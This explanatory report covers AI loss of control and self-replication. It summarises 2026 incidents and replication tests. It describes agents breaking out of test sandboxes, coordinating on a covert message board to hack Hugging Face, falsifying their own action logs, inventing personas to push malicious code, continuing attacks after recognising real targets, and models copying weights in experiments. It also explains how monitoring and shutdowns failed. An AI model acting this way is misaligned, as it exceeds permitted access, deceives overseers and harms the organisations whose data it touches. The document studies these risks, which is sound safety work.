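# Loss of control over AI systems that spread to unknown servers and damage stored data and financial records

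## What it means to lose control of an AI system that spreads

Loss of control over an AI system means that the system acts outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. In one version, the system escapes its operator's control, runs on servers that nobody has approved, and deletes or alters data there, including financial records. Parts of this have already happened, and researchers have produced other parts in tests. The complete sequence has appeared only in forecasts and planning exercises.

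### Models, weights and the off switch

An AI model that writes text and code is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer produces these numbers by training the model, and what the model can do depends on them. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. The chips sit in servers, which are computers that do work for other computers over a network.

A model by itself only turns text into text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions on computers, such as opening files, running programs, sending messages and, if someone has given it the means, making payments. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools that people have empowered to act on their own, and that might therefore replace human actors as well as assist them. Ordinary software connects the model to its tools. It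 sends the model a description of the task, carries out whatever action the model's reply calls for, sends back the result, and repeats.

Most agents are easy to cut off because every step they take needs a new computation on servers controlled by the company that provides the model. Someone who uses an agent through the company's service never holds the model's weights, even if the agent's tools run on their own laptop, so the company can stop the agent by suspending the account or refusing the next request. A copy of the weights on someone else's machine can run without sending the company any requests, and it would keep running until somebody reached the machine, cut its power or took it off the network. Moving only the connecting software to a new server would not put an agent beyond the company's control, because that software still depends on the company's model at every step. Protecting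 the weights is therefore important, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) asks governments to strengthen the security around them.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. After that, only the person or firm running a given copy can stop it, so an escape would be from that operator's control.

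A working off switch is of limited use if the user cannot reach it in time. In February 2026, a user named Summer Yue described how her agent, OpenClaw, kept deleting her email inbox after she told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended the processes by hand.

### Competing definitions

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, defines a loss-of-control event as one in which an AI system is outside human control and is doing things that neither its developers nor its users intended. A rogue AI is a system responsible for such an event. An agent that does something unwanted but stops when told does not meet the definition, because it is still under human control. The definition does not require the system to be hostile or aware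 of anything.

This definition is broad. Vermeer accepts that incidents might take many forms and vary widely in severity, but he analyzes only the most severe, in which a rogue AI has spread or is likely to spread across the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic risk to human well-being and the continuity of the US government. He doubts that any of the three technical countermeasures he examines would work reliably. The incident with Yue's inbox was far less severe, but her agent did meet both conditions for a few minutes.

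This case would not meet the stricter test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026. That test requires the human operator to be "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes, a state the institute calls hypothetical. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) also limits his scheme to catastrophes, and sorts them by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The distinction matters in practice because he thinks the impossible cases call for immediate investment in resilience, so that an AI system has less to attack.

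Chinese policy documents give replication a more central place in loss of control. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua CISS) bases its definition on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquires outside resources, replicates itself, develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for control. Self-awareness is awkward to include because there is no agreed test for it, and an agent can copy a file or empty a database without it.

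The varied meanings of "loss of control" are a recognised problem. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) proposes to relate them through a method from safety engineering, in which a controller (a person, a program or an institution) acts to keep a system within set bounds, called safety constraints. For a company's accounts, one constraint might be that no single agent may delete a ledger entry. Control fails when the system leaves its bounds and the controller does not bring it back, either because the controller's commands have no effect or because the controller has not noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, thinks detection is the weak point because it has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

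The word "rogue" has critics. Fortune (2026) quoted one who finds it risky to describe AI systems in such language, and who said that Anthropic's agents in one incident were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in Scientific American about an OpenAI agent that left its test environment. He said that somebody had set the agent a task and it cheated to get through it. These objections are a fair warning against reading malice into software, but they are weaker against Vermeer's definition, under which an agent can pursue exactly the goal it received and still be rogue if it uses unintended means and nobody can stop it.

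### Four types of rogue activity

In October 2026 the AI safety writer Oliver Sourbut proposed a more concrete vocabulary. His *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* names four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He says AI systems have already done the first two, and considers the other two hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

Breaking in means gaining access to a system without authorisation. Anything connected to the internet can in principle be broken into, through technical means or by tricking a person. Human criminals do this every day, so an AI system that breaks in is one more intruder among many. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from intrusions at trillions of dollars a year but still regards the problem as largely manageable, because defenders spend much of their effort finding and repairing weaknesses before attackers find them, or as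 soon as they do.

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A breakout occurs when an agent acts beyond the systems it had permission to use. The model's weights stay on its operator's computers and the model still runs there, so the operator can switch it off if someone realises what is happening. In a full escape, the model runs on computers that its operator does not control, and the operator can no longer switch it off.

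Insider infiltration, in the ordinary sense, is the abuse of a trusted position from within. It deserves attention in the case of financial records because an AI agent that a company uses to keep its books already has a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) for the data it might damage, so it would not need to break in.

One incident can combine several types. Sourbut's running example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models carried out the attack while trying to solve a hacking challenge in a test. They broke out of one environment and into another. An agent whose testers have given it internet access can also attack an outside company without breaking out of anything. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours mentions an earlier breakout, in which an Anthropic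 model worked its way, in several steps, out of a restricted environment and onto the open internet. Sourbut worries that people who confuse these types will overreact to some incidents and pay too little attention to others. Headlines about an AI that "escaped" usually describe a breakout, after which the operator still had the weights and could shut the system down.

### Capability and propensity

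Assessing a model's capability to do any of this requires different evidence from assessing its propensity to do it without being asked.

To measure capability, researchers give the model the task directly, often with its safeguards reduced, and record its best result. Tests of whether models can copy themselves to other machines mostly work this way. Success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better tools or a second attempt might have changed the result. To measure propensity, researchers give the model a different task, leave the forbidden option available, and count how often the model takes it. That rate can change with the wording of the task, the pressure to finish it, and whether the model detects that it is being tested.

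The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence about both capability and propensity. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, in order to see the models' full abilities, so the attack is a poor guide to how a model with its safeguards in place would behave. However, OpenAI had not expected the way the agent got out of its environment, which is relevant to propensity. There is broader evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's May 2026 assessment of AI use inside leading AI companies listed 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. These incidents show that the tendency exists outside experiments designed to provoke it. They do not give a rate, which would require the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, and there are probably more cases that companies have not disclosed.

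Capabilities tend to emerge as by-products of other improvements, so a developer can end up with a model that can replicate itself without aiming for one. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the same progress that makes a model better at writing code might let it write code to replicate itself. Even if the model has no propensity to use a capability harmfully, a person could use it to do harm.

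### Three routes to damaged data

When a company finds its customer table empty, the cause may be an authorised agent that made a mistake, a worm that people released, or an AI system acting on its own initiative, and the company cannot tell which from the table alone.

An authorised agent has permission to be where it is. It can misread or lose track of an instruction and delete the wrong thing, as happened with Yue's inbox. The damage is usually limited to what the agent's credentials allow, and withdrawing those credentials stops it.

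A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. People have written worms for decades without AI, and a worm may carry instructions to delete or scramble whatever it reaches. If it does what its makers intended, nobody has lost control in Vermeer's sense, however severe the damage. If the makers built AI into the worm or used AI to write it, Grey and Segerie would call this misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm.

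Grey and Segerie use the term misalignment for cases where an AI system, acting on its own initiative, causes harm despite good human intentions. Only misalignment leads to a rogue AI in the full sense of the scenario. They acknowledge that their risk categories overlap, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. For example, misuse could turn into loss of control if someone deliberately released an AI-driven worm and then found that it ignored the limits they had set.

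Telling the routes apart matters most in an emergency. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many added that if a rogue AI was responsible, its spread through so many systems might make an effective response nearly impossible. The scenario was extreme, since the AI also controlled robots, drones and the control systems of water and power supplies. But a single bank with a corrupted ledger would face the same difficulty in working out who or what was responsible.

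The kind of harm done to the data matters as much as who caused it. Exposure means that someone has read or copied data they should not have. The records remain correct and usable, but no repair can make the copy private again. A full escape would also expose the model's weights, the developer's most valuable file. Loss of access means that the data have been deleted or that their owner cannot read them, as when criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand payment. People generally notice this quickly because work stops, and a good backup can restore the data.

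Alteration is harder to deal with. It damages data integrity, which means that stored data are complete and have been changed only by those entitled to change them. Every program may keep running normally after an account number is changed or a payment is moved from one customer to another, so the alteration can go unnoticed until every backup contains it. If a firm keeps the last thirty nightly copies of its accounts and discovers a false entry forty days after it was altered, all thirty copies contain the error. The firm then needs an independent record, such as a bank's, to establish the true figure.

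### The chain of steps

For the full scenario to occur, four things have to succeed in order.

1. Getting out: the system acts beyond the computers it had permission to use, and nobody stops it in time.
2. Copying: a working copy of the model, weights included, starts up on machines that its operator does not control, and further copies follow on other machines.
3. Damaging data: the copies reach systems that hold records of value, with enough access to delete or change them.
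4. Resisting removal: enough copies survive, or return, after people have found them and tried to clear them out.

The chance of the full sequence is the chance that the system gets out, multiplied by the chance that it copies itself once out, and so on for each later step. If each of the four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, one attempt in sixteen would complete the sequence. Nobody knows the real values, and this example only illustrates how quickly the overall chance falls when several uncertain steps must all succeed. However, a model skilled enough for one step is more likely to be skilled enough for the next, and companies run so many agents that even a small chance per attempt can add up.

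Serious harm can occur without every step in the chain. An authorised agent can wreck a database without leaving its permitted systems or copying anything, and a worm written by people can spread and destroy data without any AI system deciding to do so. These cases are evidence of how easily data can be harmed, but not that an AI system would get out and copy itself first. Similarly, a model that copies itself between laboratory machines on instruction has completed the copying step only under those conditions. The result does not establish whether the model could have reached those machines from its developer's servers, whether it would have tried, or how long the copies would have lasted once someone started looking for them.

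## AI agents that have already left their permitted systems

AI agents acted beyond their permitted systems several times in 2026, so the first step of the chain has already happened. Most documented cases began in a test of hacking ability or a training run, and the agents were usually trying to finish an assigned task. They broke into real companies' systems and copied private data. No model copied its own weights elsewhere in any public case.

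### The message board inside OpenAI

The best documented case started in May 2026 at OpenAI. The company was training research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and on many tasks it was not allowed to contact the internet or other agents. On 12 May, an agent used a software package store shared by many of the agents to leave a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some had also reached the internet.

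OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in July did not know about the message board. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a monitoring alert on 27 June also led responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package store. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

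### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these problems, and 93% of the problems that came up on the message board were among those 198.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined it. A few declined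 and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical. The investigators had access to more than a thousand full transcripts, but OpenAI could redact what they published, and their work mostly covered 7 to 13 July.

In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first described the models as going after test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer. The agents already had a way to produce the secret strings. They had also read the paper that introduced the test, and inferred from it that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They went to Hugging Face hoping to find other runs of the test that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether they had used the intended flaw, so the attack did not improve their scores.

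An agent trying to fool a scorer has a reason to falsify records. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had successfully faked, all on a small scale. Whenever agents explained why, they meant to deceive the scorer, not a person. Even small-scale falsification is worrying, because people use the same transcripts to reconstruct incidents.

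At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also reached a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet to use four accounts on four outside services.

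The harm was mainly the exposure of private data, some of which agents reposted in public datasets. The agents also created new workloads on Hugging Face's servers and modified one private code repository, but their proposed code change never went into use. OpenAI also mentions agents that took destructive actions to stop others from transferring private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and the company verified that the software it distributes was clean.

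Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, through monitoring that uses AI to sort security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The attack had slowed by then, partly because many of the agents, including the ones coordinating it, had finished their test runs. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected. It linked the attack to its own agents three days later, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored.

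### The intrusion of 19 July

A separate intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems alerted the company. Agents had been working on these systems since 9 July, when one placed a substitute file in the package store under the name of a trusted one. This was an attempt at silent alteration, since any job fetching the trusted file could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that another job ran it.

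On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of research computers and reached stored keys for OpenAI's cloud services. They also changed network settings in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes an OpenAI account in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The agents therefore altered data as well as reading it, though the altered data controlled tests, and OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

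A security alert about unusual account activity exposed the intrusion the same day. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected computers, a database and storage. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. Staff then found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. The company had needed six more days to find every running version, even though it was searching its own computers and had full access to them.

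OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it had not run them on these tests. It later ran its current monitoring on the old transcripts and found that the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Agents with permission to use the web

In September, outside researchers reported traces of what appeared to be OpenAI agents on at least 12 more websites. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that the researchers believed these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The agents had permission to use the web, but they exceeded it by posting messages to one another on other people's sites and using other people's access keys.

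Most of what the agents reached was public. They used access keys that the keys' owners had left exposed to get crime figures from an FBI site, which publishes such figures anyway. They also changed stored data in small ways, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Some of the activity left one person's access key in a public log. A group called the Nightingale collective found much of this by searching the web, and critics faulted OpenAI for not disclosing an earlier case on a German wiki. It is less clear when and how this activity stopped than it is for the July incident.

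Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had also exceeded their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that they gathered only public information from the Department of Education, and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The Department of Education found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the department's site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. A Fortune headline of 25 September reported a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. This would be more serious, since it would expose customer data, which OpenAI had ruled out for the July incident.

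### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the live internet again. Its task involved searching the web, but OpenAI had meant to limit it to an offline copy. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the agent reached a public chatbot service. Press accounts describe unauthorised access but no damage to data.

According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient.

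OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI has since resumed frontier training without live internet access and built a central system for halting jobs.

### Cases at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Meta

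After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looked for similar cases. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which staff found six where Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in total. The tests were hacking exercises run with an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude therefore had no barrier to get past to reach the internet, and for most of each run it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

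In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database, where it could access several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs against this company, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems and was available for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. The model also tried several times to obtain money for a phone number it needed to open an account, but failed. It had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were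 real, but later concluded again that everything was simulated.

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against reading much into three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

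Anthropic reported that Claude accessed or copied data, but did not report any deletion. The company stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the first day of the review, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything, even though the earliest incidents dated from April.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier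 posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. No agent had tried to break out of its sandbox. The institute admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

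Meta also disclosed that one of its models had attacked an outside company. Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* reports that Meta learned of the attack from a testing partner. Simonnet argues that these incidents resulted from weak containment rather than from the models' capabilities. That explanation fits Anthropic's and AISI's cases, where internet access was open, but it fits OpenAI's less well because its agents found previously unknown flaws.

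In an earlier case, in April 2026, Anthropic told its Claude Mythos Preview model to try to escape from a restricted test environment. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that the model succeeded, alerted a researcher with an unexpected email and published details of what it had done. Because the model had been told to escape, the case is evidence that it could do so, but not that it would try without instructions.

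### What Anthropic's sandbox rates predict

Anthropic tests how readily models break out of a sandbox by putting them in a deliberately weakened one and counting how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

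The fall from 39% is large enough to suggest a real change in behaviour under these conditions. The gap between the two newer models means very little, since it would be 31 cases against 33 in a set of 1,000 scenarios.

AISI's incident offers a rough check on the highest figure. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in one of 35. The setting was quite different and the numbers are small, but Mythos 5 often overstepped its limits in both organisations' tests.

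Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so these rates don't show how likely an agent is to break out during ordinary work, where most tasks offer no such opening and come with safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Even a low rate can produce many violations, however. If agents met a comparable opening 10,000 times and behaved as they did in the test, a rate of 3.1% would mean about 310 violations. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The test counts the use of resources outside the sandbox, so it does not measure whether a model would copy its weights or delete records.

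### Checking reports of incidents

Much of what the public knows about agent incidents comes from news stories and company posts, which can be wrong about the cause. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built ROGUE-AI to check these reports. Its AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's review of what went wrong. Of 253 incidents, they confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after correcting a detail such as a date or a number. Sources contradicted two, and seven remained unconfirmed. According to the headline of one contradicted report, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

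The system then rebuilds an incident offline in two versions. One contains the hazard that the report blames, and the other is the same except that the hazard is missing. Current models attempt the task several times in each version, and ordinary code inspects the result to decide whether harm occurred. The effect of the hazard on a model M is

τ_M = Pr[harm | hazard present] − Pr[harm | hazard removed],

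where the experimenter sets the hazard in both cases. If τ_M is above zero, the blamed cause really does make the harm more likely for that model.

An OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals, and the government opened an investigation in response. When researchers rebuilt the incident, five current models entered the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 30 without it. This supports the reported cause but cannot establish what the original agent did, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs.

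Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. This figure slightly overstates the method's success, because a replication counts as successful if even one session ends in harm. The rates per session are more informative. The five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, which include accidental database deletions, an agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary danger. Most harm from agents so far has therefore come from authorised work going wrong, and the breakouts at OpenAI are unusual.

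### No public case of a full escape

No publicly documented incident shows a model running beyond its operator's reach. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of its three incidents. OpenAI's agents ran programs on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI has reported no copy of the model leaving its computers. OpenAI was also able to shut the model down and secure the weights.

The public record is probably incomplete, since Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing old transcripts and outsiders found the wiki activity. Neither method would work well on a full escape, because a model running on a stranger's machine would leave no transcripts with its developer. Still, companies and outside researchers searched hard after July and found many breakouts but no escaped model. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that agents inside leading AI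 companies could plausibly have started small unsanctioned deployments at that time, but could not have made them highly robust.

Some of what the agents left behind outlasted them. At Hugging Face they installed small programs that kept checking for new instructions, and inside OpenAI they set up programs that sent information to the message board even after the agent that created them had finished. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in storage. In AISI's exercise, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had created. Shutting down an agent did not undo its work, so OpenAI and Hugging Face both had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

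## Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves to other machines

There is no public case of a full escape, so the evidence on whether a model could copy itself to other machines comes from tests. In tests in 2026, AI agents broke into machines that researchers had made vulnerable and installed working copies of a model there. In some runs, the copy then did the same to another machine. The researchers had instructed the agents to do this, and nobody was defending the machines.

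### What a working copy needs

A copy of a model's weights can run only on a machine that has software to load them and compute replies, and chips with enough memory to hold them. To work as an agent, the copy also needs software that connects it to tools. Setting this up requires access to the machine and permission to store very large files and start programs on it. The copy then has to keep running, even though the machine's owner may want the chips back for other work.

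The need for memory rules out most computers. The amount is roughly

memory ≈ N × b + working space,

where N is the number of weights in the model and b is the number of bytes that store each one. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 122 billion weights and fills about 119 gigabytes, so b is close to 1. At the research group Palisade, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran this model on two H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent as a pair. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed only one A100 chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Both are also below the size that the research group Epoch AI treats as the limit for a high-end consumer graphics card. The most capable closed models, whose weights stay on their developers' servers, may need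 much more hardware than any of these.

Moving the 119-gigabyte file also takes time, about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A defender could look for a transfer of that size, or for chips that are suddenly busy. But both are routine at companies that run AI models themselves, and these companies are also the most likely to own the chips the model needs.

### Early tests with the target already open

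Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2025) gave agents direct access to the target machine, so the agents did not have to break in. Air and colleagues report that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B replicated itself in 70% of attempts under these conditions. The remaining work was mostly routine system administration: finding the files, moving them, installing the software and starting it. The result showed that a fairly small model could do this work unaided, but the test did not measure whether the model could have gained access to a machine without the owner's permission.

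RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, covered more of the process but scored the parts separately. Its tasks involve obtaining resources, getting model weights out of storage, setting up a model on new computers, and persisting there. The best result that Air and colleagues cite is from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families.

That score is a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

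pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

A model scores 50% on this measure if it has only about a 7% chance of success on each try. The chance of success over many tries is relevant to a company that runs thousands of agents, but it greatly overstates the chance for a single escaped agent that might get one try before somebody notices.

Separate scores also don't show whether an agent can complete the tasks in sequence. An agent may be able to steal a password in one test and install a model in another, yet lose track of the password when doing both in a row. RepliBench never tested the whole sequence, so it could not measure how often this happens. Still, success in AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to figures that Air and colleagues take from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

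### Whether models try to copy themselves unasked

Those tests all measured whether models can copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether they would try, by putting 21 agents under operational pressure and giving them access to a cluster, a group of computers managed as one. More than half of the models attempted to replicate. This high share is hard to interpret because software that manages a cluster routinely starts and stops copies of programs as demand changes. An agent that starts more copies of itself there may be overdoing a normal administrative task. It has not tried to leave its operator's control, and it did not need to break into anything.

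Other experiments came closer to an attempted escape. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In a study by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This difference suggests that the model's situation mattered far more than any general tendency to spread, and ordinary deployments seldom resemble the experimental situation.

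As of its December 2025 trends report, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may not have a persistent motivation to replicate. They think this could change, because developers are training models to pursue longer tasks, and an agent with a long task does better if it keeps running and controls more resources. This prediction is theoretical, and the incidents of 2026 support only part of it. OpenAI's agents took control of more computers but did not copy their own weights.

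### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

In May 2026 Palisade published the first test in which a model had to break into a machine and then put a complete copy of itself there. Most runs took place on one server divided into two isolated environments, which stood in for separate machines. The agent ran in one, and the other held a web application in which Air and colleagues had planted a single flaw. The application also stored login details for the machine it ran on. They told the agent which target to attack and what to install, but left it to find the flaw and decide how to copy itself. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests at the end.

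The team carried out over 1,000 runs in all, across several models and four types of flaw. These are the results against the first target:

| Model | Weights it had to install | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
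| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models in the table copied themselves. The closed models, Claude and GPT, ran on their developers' servers throughout and could not reach their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights to install. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left a working Qwen model on the target, and Qwen would have had to do any further spreading. To replicate itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which this experiment did not test.

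Excluding refusals raises the success rates of some models considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its 82 runs, and its success rate is 33% without those runs and 15% with them. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the rate is 19% without refusals and 7% with them. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of capability, because a run that the model refuses at the start doesn't show how well it would have done. It also makes sense for judging the risk that people misuse open weights, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In ordinary use of a closed model, refusals are a real obstacle, but they can be inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second, and 78% of the time against the third.

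The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months apart, is too big to be chance. With 36 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%. The evidence that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4 is weaker. Both succeeded in 33% of runs, but the intervals are wide, at about 22% to 47% and 20% to 50%, and the two models did different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to install a larger model that needs two chips, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own smaller weights to a machine with one chip.

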